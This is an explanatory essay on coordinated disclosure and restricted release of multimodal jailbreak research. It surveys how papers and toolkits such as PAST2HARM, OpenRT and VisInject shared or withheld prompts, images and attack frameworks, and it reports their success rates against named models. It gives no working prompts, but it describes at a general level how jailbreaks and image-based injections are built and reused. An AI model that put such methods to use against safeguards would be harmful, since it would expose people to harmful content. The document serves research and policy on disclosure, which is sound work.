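# Responsible disclosure and restricted release of jailbreak tools for multimodal AI models

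## What a jailbreak disclosure involves

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce what its safety rules are meant to prevent. People outside the AI companies find many of them, and whoever finds one has to decide what to publish and whom to tell first. People in computer security have argued over the same decision for decades, under the name "responsible disclosure" and more recently "coordinated disclosure". Multimodal models, which take in or produce more than text, bring additional difficulties. These models include generators that make images or videos from written descriptions, assistants that answer questions about photographs, and systems that hold spoken conversations.

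The vendor, the company that develops or hosts such a model, trains it to refuse harmful requests. It often adds a safety classifier, a smaller, separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. When a jailbreak first gets past these defenses, the researcher may be the only person who knows. The researcher can report it to the vendor and wait for a fix, post the working input online, write a conference paper that describes the result but omits the input, or do nothing. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a summary of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, describes a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what to do with the knowledge and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" until nothing more needs to be done and nobody else needs to know.

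Some jailbreaks work for only one kind of request, while universal jailbreaks work across many. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks, but they warn that a narrow jailbreak aimed at a high-risk subject is also dangerous. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of the large vendors before release.

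### The parts of a jailbreak project

A team with a result worth publishing has usually produced several things that it can release separately. The text of the paper explains the idea and gives the results, typically as an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the jailbreak got a harmful answer. The attack dataset is the fixed collection of prompts, images or recordings that the team used for the test. The attack framework is software that generates new jailbreaks automatically. A vendor can block every entry in a fixed dataset, but anyone who has the framework can generate new ones. The team also has the successful outputs, which are the pictures, sounds or instructions that the model should have refused to make, and logs that record each request and answer along with the time and the model version.

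Different readers need different parts of a disclosure. A customer who wants to know whether a product is safe needs little more than the success rate. Another laboratory needs at least the dataset to check that rate. A vendor needs detail closer to what the logs contain. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It has fields for the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, the steps that reproduce it, the policy it violates and figures on how often the bad output appears. A private report can therefore be much fuller than a public paper about the same jailbreak.

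In a partial release, a team publishes some of its text, data and code and withholds the rest. Under gated access, it gives the withheld material to applicants who pass vetting or sign terms of use. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes a similar practice in software security called "limited" disclosure, in which the finder tells the public enough to take precautions but withholds the proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of the attack. This is meant to slow attackers down until the vendor has built and distributed a fix. A jailbreak may never get such a fix, which would leave no clear point at which to release the withheld material.

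### What software security handed down

In the nineteenth century, locksmiths were already arguing about whether to keep the faults of locks within the trade. The modern institutions for disclosing software flaws date from November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, brought down large parts of the early internet. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, describes the response as isolated and uncoordinated, with duplicated effort and conflicting solutions. A confidential memo to the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, recommended a team on call around the clock. The Computer Emergency Response Team opened at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM. Its coordination centre, CERT/CC, has since taken in reports of software flaws, coordinated fixes among the affected vendors and published advisories.

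In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list for full disclosure, which means publishing all the details of a flaw at once, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked the practice as "information anarchy" in a 2001 essay, and the phrase "responsible disclosure" grew out of that essay. Microsoft later asked people to say "coordinated disclosure", under which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The period between telling the vendor and telling the public is called the embargo.

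An embargo without a deadline would let a vendor keep a report secret indefinitely. In October 2000, CERT/CC addressed this by announcing that it would publish vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active exploitation. Menke (2000) reported the rule in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has that rule, and explains that CERT/CC does not simply wait for a fix because people who discover flaws and have no responsible outlet often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act.

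AI developers borrowed the vocabulary of software security early. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, released them in stages, and called the plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recount the episode as a warning. They observe that OpenAI's critics used the same vocabulary just as freely to argue for publishing everything, and that neither side had shown that AI research was comparable to software security.

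### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Programmers can usually fix a software flaw by finding and rewriting the faulty lines, often within weeks. A model learns its behaviour from data, so there is no faulty line to rewrite. The vendor instead adds a filter or trains the model further, which makes the jailbreak work less often. In mid-2026, Anthropic addressed a reported bypass of its Claude Fable 5 model with a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, as reported in UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

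Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They can both be right, because blocking a reported technique may be quick while building a model that resists the next one takes longer. Research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. This is awkward for a researcher under embargo, because a vendor can truthfully announce a fix while a variant of the same jailbreak still works.

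The same flaw also tends to affect models from several companies. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable" and complain that many researchers tell one developer and ignore the other affected firms. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic tried the Fable 5 bypass on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and got the same behaviour from all of them. The guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) says jailbreaks found on small models have also worked on the most advanced ones. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

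CERT/CC met an extreme form of this problem when it published a notice that specially altered inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) discusses who should have been notified, given that the inventors of the method had not deployed the systems and nobody had a list of the companies that had. A jailbreak that works on five named chatbots is easier to handle, but it still means telling five vendors, and CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every party added to an embargo and every extension of it. Reporting centres built for AI might take over some of this work. One tool, FLARE-AI, already passes reports to CERT/CC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

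Open-weight models are harder to fix because anyone can download their parameters, and the developer cannot recall or patch copies that have already been downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. The closest case in CERT/CC's experience is a household device that needs new firmware or physical replacement, which may happen slowly or never. If a jailbreak works on both hosted and open-weight models, the hosted ones may be fixed by the time the embargo ends while downloaded copies remain as vulnerable as before.

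### What images and audio add

A jailbroken text model often produces instructions that someone still has to carry out, but an image can do harm as soon as it exists. Longpre and Appel list non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms that general-purpose AI is already causing, and such an image wrongs the person it depicts even if a researcher generated it to measure a jailbreak's success rate. Some images are also illegal to possess, so a researcher may not be able to lawfully keep or send the proof that a jailbreak works.

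Redaction helps less with images than with text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a 2025 report to a vendor that contained redacted screenshots of guidance on building a chemical weapon. When the dangerous steps in a text are blacked out, a reader can still see what sort of answer the model gave, but blurring an image removes much of the evidence along with the harm. An image generator's logs also contain its images, so a team that wants to share the logs but withhold the images has to separate them first.

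Sound poses a different problem. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the phone. The fraud worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of identity. That habit is useful and deeply rooted, and no vendor can change it with a software update. Software that recognises fake voices would have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people.

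Multimodal models can also take pictures and recordings as inputs. The attack dataset is then a folder of files, and a reader who can upload a file may be able to carry out the attack.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a given publication will do more to promote misuse or to prevent it, starting with what attackers would have known anyway. Publication changes little for attackers who would have discovered the technique themselves or learned it from one another, or for those who could not use it. It most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

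What the team releases determines who falls into that zone. A strong scientific insight helps capable groups that had come close to it on their own. Code matters more to weaker groups, because the capable ones could rebuild it from the paper. Easy-to-use tools help groups that are weaker still. By this reasoning, the attack framework is the riskiest part of a jailbreak project to publish, and a success rate is among the safest.

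The same tests apply to defenders, who may also know already or may be unable to use what they learn. The value of a disclosure to defenders also depends on whether an effective defence exists and how hard it is to deploy. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design, for example, does not help anyone shelter from a nuclear attack. Where a defence does exist, a software patch can install automatically overnight, but replacing hardware can take far longer. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. He saw no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

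Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh the harm.

Their conclusion does not carry over unchanged to jailbreaks. They were thinking of faked voices and machine-written news, which exploit how people trust each other. A jailbreak exploits a weakness that lies at least partly in a vendor's product. If the model runs only on the vendor's servers, the vendor can protect every user by installing one filter, which favours disclosure under the framework. Reporting a jailbreak to a willing vendor of a hosted model, and publishing afterwards, therefore looks much like ordinary software practice, while publishing a jailbreak of an open-weight model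 looks more like publishing the flaw in the locks.

### The cases for openness and for restraint

Advocates of openness can point to how common jailbreaks are. If simple public methods produce them by the hundred, withholding one will not stop a determined attacker, though it may well stop an academic or a small developer who would have built a defence. CERT/CC records two older arguments for full disclosure, that customers can press the vendor to act and that other researchers can reproduce the result. Vendors also have reasons to play a problem down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast of models that withstand outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that boast. Withholding material may also offer less protection than it appears to. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show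 that OpenAI's caution was futile.

The argument for restraint rests largely on timing. An attacker can use a working input within minutes of publication, while the vendor's new filter comes later and never reaches open-weight copies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want far more disclosure than vendors now allow, but even they say that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post on social media. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which suggests that people in the Goldilocks zone exist. A private report gives the vendor nearly everything it could have learned from a public one. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else would have published the work soon anyway. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

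It seems better to withhold working inputs and attack frameworks that unlock serious harm, at least until vendors have had time to respond. The case for openness is stronger for the flaw's existence, its severity and the vendor's response, because these details give an attacker little, and customers and governments have few other ways to learn them. The method section is harder to decide on, since a description full enough for another laboratory to check is probably full enough for an attacker to copy. Official advice has not settled the matter. When OpenAI and Anthropic opened bug bounties for jailbreaks, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute broadly welcomed them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies left open how public such programmes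 should be, and how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model is in use.

### Five questions for every case

Release decisions vary so much that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. What did the researchers publish? "The code is available" can mean a script that recomputes a table or a complete attack framework.
2. What did they withhold, and could a competent reader rebuild it from the rest?
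3. Whom did they tell: one vendor, every affected vendor, a government, or nobody?
4. When did they tell them? Notice on the morning of publication gives a vendor no time to repair anything.
5. What followed? A vendor may have repaired the model or ignored the report, and others may have reused the material, for research or for harm.

The last question is the hardest to answer, especially where researchers or vendors chose not to disclose. CERT/CC likewise says that data on the effects of not disclosing software flaws are scarce, because those flaws are hidden by definition.

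## Multimodal papers that released part of their material

In May 2026 a research team published PAST2HARM, an attack framework that gets image generators to make pictures they should refuse. The team tested it on GPT Image 2, Gemini Nano Banana Pro and Stable Diffusion XL, and notified the safety teams at their developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI, before submitting the paper. It redacted the sensitive images in the paper and released part of its attack dataset. It promised the rest to vetted safety researchers under a data use agreement, which limits what they may do with the files.

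The release was cautious in some respects, but the team published most of the attack and withheld mainly evidence that it worked.

### What PAST2HARM kept back

The dataset contains 100 harmful requests from public benchmarks, a rewritten version of each that is more likely to get past a model's defences, and the resulting images. The team released all the jailbreak prompts but withheld most of the images because many were too harmful to distribute safely. The images it did release include some of the most severe. The team's ethics statement says it describes the rewritten prompts only "at a high level of abstraction", but the paper prints some of them word for word. An appendix lists the experimental settings, and the team calls the attack pipeline "fully reproducible". It admits that publication could enable misuse but judges that a standard benchmark is worth the risk.

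Withholding that material therefore does little to hinder someone who wants to attack an image generator. It does protect other people, because a hateful or sexual picture causes more harm each time it circulates, and a public folder of such pictures would spread them further.

The partial release makes the results harder to check. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify whether each image was a successful jailbreak, and compared its labels with human ones on a fifth of the sample. Anyone who suspects that GPT-4o counted too many successes needs to see the images it classified. Running the prompts again would produce different images, possibly from a model that the vendor has since changed. The team concedes that outsiders cannot fully audit its evaluation without controlled access, and regards this as unavoidable in research that generates harmful content.

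The notices to vendors are harder to assess because the ethics statement gives no dates or embargo length, and the team could not confirm any fixes when it wrote the paper. The team also proposed no defence, and accepts that this leaves developers to find their own fixes. Stability AI had the fewest options because Stable Diffusion XL is an open-weight model, but the company could still use the report to improve a later model or to filter requests on a service it hosts.

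The team also found that its prompts often worked on models other than their intended target, and it notes that this matters for how companies coordinate disclosure. But it lists only the three vendors whose models it tested. It says that a larger study would have meant telling more organisations earlier, and that a timely report serves the field better than a comprehensive one delayed by six months. This is a fair defence of testing only three models, but a weaker one of telling only three vendors, since notifying another vendor would not have taken six months.

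### Gated access in practice

PAST2HARM promised gated access but had not set it up when the paper appeared. The ethics statement describes the access in the future tense and does not explain who will vet applicants, what would qualify them or how they should apply. It also does not mention anyone who has received the files. The team describes the set of prompts and the selection of images as already public. Without a working application process, outsiders cannot get the gated files.

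Citing ethical considerations, Shen, Backes and colleagues restricted access to the datasets for *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025), including a collection of hateful memes. They put the datasets on the research repository Zenodo and turned on its request-access feature, so visitors can read the description but have to ask the owners for the files.

A catalogue entry for the same record gives the licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which lets anyone who has the files copy and redistribute them if they credit the source. Unless the owners add terms when they grant a request, the first person they admit could lawfully repost the whole collection. A data use agreement can forbid a named recipient to pass the files on, so the arrangement the PAST2HARM team promised would be formally stronger than the one Shen and colleagues built.

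Some teams publish everything and rely on terms of use alone. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), a jailbreak study with some multimodal cases, came with datasets that people agree, by using them, to use only for research and with credit to the researchers. *MMJailBench* (2026), a multimodal attack dataset, was likewise released "for research purposes only". Such terms might give a university or a hosting site grounds to act after someone misuses the material, but they do not prevent an attacker from obtaining all of it.

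Stricter access control takes more work because someone has to answer requests for as long as the data remain useful, which may be longer than the students who collected them stay at the university. Vetting also tends to favour applicants from well-known employers. A government institute or a large laboratory will probably get access, while an independent tester or a small developer, who may need the data more, has a harder time proving good faith.

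### What other multimodal teams told vendors

In *PolyJailbreak*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) present an attack framework against models that read text and images together. They notified "relevant model providers" through reporting channels and offered to share technical details under coordinated disclosure agreements. They left harmful outputs, high-risk prompts and step-by-step attack instructions out of the paper. In their ethics section, they do not name the providers, date the notices or say whether any provider accepted the offer.

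A vendor had to reply and agree to terms before it received the details, unlike in ordinary coordinated disclosure. This gives researchers some leverage, since they can ask for a timetable or credit before they share the details. But a vendor that is slow to reply learns little more than the public does. Attackers can start from the published description, and researchers have shown that attack code can sometimes be rebuilt from a paper alone.

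Before submitting *PiCo*, their paper on jailbreaking models through images, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the teams behind GPT-4V, Gemini Pro and LLaVA their attack strategy, their results and an account of how people might misuse the technique. They wanted developers to have "sufficient time" to strengthen their defences, but they do not specify how long that was. They also do not say whether they released or withheld code and data, so a reader cannot tell whether the lack of a download was a safety decision or an oversight.

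Because LLaVA is an open-weight model, its makers can do less with a report than OpenAI can. A scheme from software security suggests who else could help. Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, sort the parties who may need a report into four groups:

- suppliers, who make a component;
- developers, who build a product with it;
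- platforms, which distribute the product;
- public authorities.

One company often fills the first three roles for a hosted chatbot, but different organisations can fill them for LLaVA. A firm that has built a product on the model can filter requests to its own copy, and a site that offers the model for download can add a warning. Liu and colleagues don't mention either kind of recipient. Notifying the makers of an open-weight model is worthwhile, but the firms that use the model and the sites that distribute it may be best placed to act.

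In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed known jailbreaks for models that accept speech input and tested a selection on ten models that anyone can download. They argued that coordinated disclosure was not required, and that they had no duty to notify anyone, because they introduced no new technique, unpublished vulnerability or exploit for a specific target. This is reasonable for the techniques, since an embargo on public knowledge would protect nobody. But their measurements of which public attack works best on which named model were new, and are useful both to someone choosing an attack and to the model's developer. The researchers could have sent developers an early copy with almost no effort.

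Feng and colleagues are less clear about what they will release. In an appendix, they promise to publish their evaluation code, attack configuration files, scripts for generating the audio variations, and aggregate results, but to withhold the models' harmful answers. In their ethics section, however, they say they will not release "attack automation pipelines, or reusable jailbreak tooling" that would make misuse substantially easier. The configuration files and generation scripts together come close to being such tooling. The two passages are compatible if scripts that repeat one experiment differ enough from a finished tool that anyone can use against a product. A skilled programmer may be able to turn one into the other in an afternoon, but someone who cannot program would find it much harder.

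### Papers that split the material differently

In three of these four multimodal projects, the researchers explicitly withheld some or all of the harmful outputs. Three 2026 papers on text models made different choices about what to release. In October, the REPRO team released its attack framework, withheld its corpus of attacks and explained why it had not notified any vendor. In June, the UniAttack team published its attack templates and encrypted its results. In November, the JailBound team released its code and withheld its prompts and records.

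| Project | Published or promised | Held back | What a reader can do with the public part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAST2HARM | All jailbreak prompts, some images, experimental settings | Most of the images | Reuse the prompts and repeat the method |
| PolyJailbreak, by Wang and colleagues | A description of the framework and its results | Harmful outputs, high-risk prompts, step-by-step instructions | Try to rebuild the framework |
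| PiCo, by Liu and colleagues | A description of the method, with an example | No statement on code or data | Try to rebuild the method |
| Audio study, by Feng and colleagues | Evaluation code, configuration files, generation scripts, aggregate results (promised) | Harmful answers | Generate new test recordings |
| REPRO | The attack framework | The corpus of attacks | Generate new jailbreaks |
| UniAttack | Attack templates | Results, which are public only in encrypted form | Put new requests into the templates |
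| JailBound | Code | Prompts and records | Run the code on other requests |

### Which part carries the risk

The argument for releasing the data but withholding the framework is that the framework stays useful to attackers for longer. A vendor can block a fixed attack dataset and train a safety classifier on it to catch close copies, but an attacker can run a framework against each new filter until something gets through.

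This reasoning holds for a hosted model whose vendor is paying attention. It fails for downloaded copies of open-weight models, unless whoever runs the copy adds a filter, because both the dataset and the model it targets are fixed.

The line between data and framework is also not always clear. UniAttack's templates are text, so a researcher could classify them as data, but they work more like a small framework because a reader can insert any request. A list of 100 finished prompts covers only the 100 subjects that the researchers picked. A more useful test is whether the released item accepts requests that its makers did not choose. Attack frameworks, templates and generation scripts do, but finished prompts and recordings mostly do not, unless a reader can easily work out the pattern behind them. By this measure, the REPRO, UniAttack and JailBound teams all released the riskier part. The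 PAST2HARM team did much the same by publishing its method in such detail, even though it is the only one of the four with a plan for vetting readers.

Withholding the data can still do some good. Running a framework takes some skill, and often money for computing, while copying a prompt takes neither. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's point that ready-made tools give the most help to the weakest groups. The attacker to fear with chemical weapons is persistent and fairly capable, so the framework is the greater danger. But the person likely to make sexual images of a classmate is a teenager who will paste in whatever works, and a public list of working prompts could do more harm than software the teenager cannot install. The rule that data are safer than frameworks grew up around text models, and it is weaker for multimodal ones because much of the misuse of image generators is this casual.

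Researchers who publish their frameworks reasonably argue that others cannot verify the results if the framework is withheld. With only the dataset, another laboratory can check whether the prompts work, but not how many attempts the framework needed to produce them or whether the researchers published only the most successful ones. It also cannot test a new defence properly, because a filter trained on the published prompts may block little else, and only fresh attacks would expose this. Withholding the framework can therefore leave a vendor and its customers with too much confidence in the filter.

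REPRO's split addresses most of this objection. Anyone can use the framework to generate new attacks and test a model or a defence against them. Without the original attacks, they cannot reproduce the original figures exactly, but they can check whether their results are similar. The drawback is that attackers have the framework too.

Encrypting the released file, as UniAttack did, is a partial solution. Publishing an encrypted file commits a team to its contents, and the team can later give a reviewer the key to confirm that it had these results at the time. But anyone can keep a copy of the file, and if the key leaks, the team cannot stop people from opening their copies. With a request-access page, the team can at least stop granting access when something goes wrong, although it cannot retrieve files it has already sent.

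A few competent people outside the team could still check the figures without a public download, by running the framework under an agreement and reporting their results. For a universal jailbreak of a hosted model, the safest arrangement is probably to give the framework to the affected vendors and to two or three independent laboratories, and to publish the success rates along with a sample of prompts that the vendors have already blocked. Everyone else would then have to trust the laboratories, which is a real loss by the standards of open science, but a smaller one than having to trust the authors alone. None of the seven teams describes quite this arrangement, though Wang and colleagues' offer to vendors covers part of it.

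### What conferences ask for

Researchers also make these decisions with a particular conference in mind. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. JailBound answered "yes", which fits the decision to withhold its prompts and records. A July 2025 paper that released its attack code answered "not applicable", which under the checklist's guidelines means that the paper poses no such risk.

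The wording of the question may explain how that happened. It mentions data and models, with language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples, but not attack code. A team can therefore publish a complete attack framework and believe in good faith that the question does not apply. If the main danger lies in tools that accept new requests, the checklist omits the most important kind of release. NeurIPS also accepts a "no" with a proper justification, so the question requires authors to take a position more than it restricts what they release.

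Security conferences have a longer tradition of disclosure. However, when Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten leading security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026, they found that most set no specific disclosure requirement. They say that security reviewers effectively demand disclosure anyway. In their sample, 16 of 23 security papers reported notifying a responsible party, compared with 4 of 19 privacy papers. These numbers are small, and the security papers were about detecting vulnerabilities in general, so they do not show how often jailbreak researchers notify vendors. They do suggest that custom influences disclosure more than written rules do.

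Existing disclosure rules may not cover jailbreaks. NDSS, one of the ten conferences, has long asked authors who report a "potentially high-impact vulnerability" to discuss their plan for responsible disclosure. Koch and colleagues point out that privacy problems are not necessarily vulnerabilities and can fall outside such rules. Jailbreaks could too, because vendors and researchers still disagree about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. ACM CCS avoided this problem in 2026 by asking for an ethics section in any paper that raises ethical concerns, and it listed responsible disclosure as one example of a step that reduces harm.

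USENIX Security has changed its rules the most. From 2023 it asked authors to consider the harm that publication itself could cause, and it recognised disclosure to the vendor as a way to reduce that harm. Its 2026 call requires authors to provide a stakeholder-based analysis of whom the research affects and how, or to justify using another method of ethics analysis. It counts companies as stakeholders and financial loss as a harm. For a jailbreak of an image generator, the stakeholders would presumably include the vendor, its customers and the people whose likenesses appear in the pictures.

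Since 2025 USENIX Security has also expected authors to share their datasets, scripts and source code by default, and to justify anything they keep back. Full release is the easiest way to comply. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025), a study of the safety filters around OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, supplied all the code and data needed to reproduce its results. Researchers who release only part of their material have to justify both what they withhold and what they publish. At USENIX Security, the PAST2HARM team would have had to defend the withheld images under the sharing policy and the published prompts under the ethics policy.

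## Multimodal toolkits and datasets released in full

Withholding part of a jailbreak project makes its results harder to check, so some teams publish everything. In January 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory released OpenRT, an attack framework that combines 37 jailbreak methods, ten of which use images. RT stands for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report tests on 20 models from 14 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Half of the models accept images.

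### OpenRT

On average, the jailbreaks succeeded on 49.14% of harmful requests. This figure is roughly the mean across all 20 models, although the abstract presents it as a high point among leading models. Individual models averaged from 13.4% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These averages are not quite comparable, because the text-only models faced 26 methods and the multimodal ones faced 35, including several image methods that rarely worked. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the answers as harmful or not.

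Anyone can download AI45Lab's *OpenRT* framework from GitHub or install it as an ordinary package from PyPI, the standard index of Python software. The GitHub page lists an AGPL-3.0 licence, which lets people use and change the code for any purpose as long as they share the source of any version they distribute or run as a public service. The page lists no further limits on use and has no warning about misuse. On the project's website, AI45Lab advertises a complete scan, from generating the attacks to reporting the results, with "just one line of command".

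The paper has no ethics section and does not discuss misuse, and the team does not mention notifying any of the 14 developers. To justify the release, the team argues that researchers had been testing different models with different small sets of attacks, which made their results hard to compare. They argue that a shared toolkit would fix this and make it harder for developers to tune their defences to a single benchmark. The team also promised to keep adding methods. SourcePulse's index entry *OpenRT by AI45Lab*, from about four months after the project began, lists more than 40 methods.

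The lack of notice matters most for the kit's most successful method. Members of the same team had already described it in a November 2025 paper, but OpenRT's tests showed that it still worked on at least 99% of requests for 19 of the 20 models, and the framework made it easy to run. Vendors would have wanted to know both facts a few weeks before the release, and the team could have told them, which would have taken 14 emails.

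### Two reasons for releasing everything

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested whether small changes to a photograph can make a model insert an attacker's chosen text into its answer to an innocent question. This is not strictly a jailbreak, because the user asks for nothing harmful, but it raises the same question about release. They published all of their code, 147 altered photographs and 6,615 pairs of answers from four small open-weight models. The licences allow almost any reuse. A public demo also lets visitors upload a photograph and download an altered copy. People downloaded the dataset about 300 times in its first month.

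The altered photographs changed the model's answer in 66.4% of the pairs, but the chosen text appeared word for word in only two, or 0.03%. Counting loosely related content raises the total to 50 pairs, or 0.76%. Liu and Lao's ethics section puts the rate at about 0.2%, which matches neither figure, though their argument would be the same with any of the three rates.

They argue that their main finding is negative, a lower success rate than the 60–80% earlier papers had reported for this kind of attack, and that other researchers need the material to check it. They also argue that an attacker would do better with methods that need fewer resources, and note that comparable benchmarks such as HarmBench and MM-SafetyBench were already public. They did not contact the vendor of any leading model because their strongest example failed on GPT-4o, in a single test they ran by hand on the ChatGPT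 website without keeping the transcript. They accept that a systematic study could change the decision.

A low success rate is a reasonable argument for publishing the data, because the data do little harm if the rate is right and other researchers need them to check whether it is. But the rate depends on what the attacker wants. By a simple comparison of wording, the altered photographs changed between 98.6% and 100% of the answers on three of the four models. A stricter judge found a substantial change in meaning in 56% to 79% of the answers. That could be enough for someone who only wants a model to misdescribe a picture, perhaps to get it past automated moderation. Liu and Lao mention this disruption, but they assess the value to an attacker by how reliably the text appears.

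The average also doesn't show which attacks worked. Both word-for-word successes involved the same model and target phrase. The dataset includes a selection of successful examples, so an attacker can start with those.

Attacks that work badly can also improve quickly. In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) used an open-weight model to make jailbreak images, then tested them on closed models. The images succeeded 52.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 39.6% on Claude 3.5 and 54.8% on Gemini 1.5, while images from an earlier method stayed below 12%. Their attack had a different aim from VisInject's, so the two results do not conflict, but they suggest that one failed attempt on GPT-4o is weak evidence about what a later version of an attack could do.

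Li and colleagues publish their procedure and settings in enough detail for a specialist to rebuild the attack, so withholding only a ready-to-use interface would stop few people who can program. The same detail also helps defenders. One adjustment to the running model cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 26% on the same images. Li and colleagues used this adjustment to explain the attack and did not present it as a finished defence, but anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model could try it. A private report to the model's developer would not have reached those people.

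Liu and Lao's other reason is that comparable work was already public. This is better than the excuse Shevlane and Dafoe reject, that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, because existing work can at least be compared with the new release. VisInject combines two published methods and uses the public weights of one of them unchanged, so a capable attacker could have built it. But the demo gives a working tool to people without programming skills, who could not have built one. Readers also don't need the demo to check the results, since they can recompute every figure from the stored judgements in about 30 seconds on a laptop. Liu and Lao's reasons therefore support releasing the data and code much better than they support releasing the demo.

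Wang and colleagues could make a similar claim for OpenRT. They list nine earlier public frameworks, including Microsoft's PyRIT, and took their 37 methods from existing papers. But the largest of those frameworks had 19 methods, only one handled images, and the OpenRT team rates all nine as harder to configure. If these improvements make OpenRT more useful to testers, they also make it more useful to attackers. Precedent is a poor guide because each release becomes the precedent for the next, so no team has to justify the combined increase in what attackers can do.

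### The ATLAS Challenge

*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the ATLAS Challenge 2025, in which 86 teams competed to jailbreak multimodal models with combinations of images and text. In the first round, the teams received 180 harmful requests and attacked two open-weight models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B. The top 20 teams advanced to a second round with harder requests and a third model whose internals they could not inspect. The top three teams won $1,200, $800 and $500. The organisers released the competition's code and data and published detailed accounts of leading entries.

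The winning team had placed fifteenth in the first round, with a success rate of about 67%. Less than a month later, it reached almost 94% on the harder task. The organisers had spent $2,500 on prizes and had several very effective attacks to publish, but no defences, because the competition had no defence track. Ying and colleagues suggest adding one in future. They also suggest tutorials and datasets to "lower entry barriers" for newcomers, which would help honest beginners and presumably malicious ones too. Their conclusion lists "the ethical complexities of adversarial research" among the remaining problems.

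Contest organisers are well placed to arrange coordinated disclosure because they choose the target models in advance. They can agree on an embargo with the developers before anyone finds a jailbreak, and make prizes conditional on respecting it. Even with open-weight targets, the developers could train the next version against the winning entries.

### What defenders gain from a fixed test set

A fixed attack dataset lets testers run the same prompts on each new version of a model. In a comparison published in 2026, one research group used 726 prompts, half text only and half combining text with an image, written by 26 professional red teamers. The group ran the prompts on four multimodal models and then on their successors, collecting 2,904 responses from each set of models. Human raters scored each response for harm without knowing which model had produced it.

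| Earlier model | Attack success rate | Successor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful answers more often than their predecessors, although they remained safer than the other two families. They also refused outright less often, which may explain some of the increase. For GPT, the whole increase came from prompts with images, where the attack success rate rose from 9% to 27%. On text-only prompts, it fell from 30% to 26%, so a tester who used only text would have reported an improvement.

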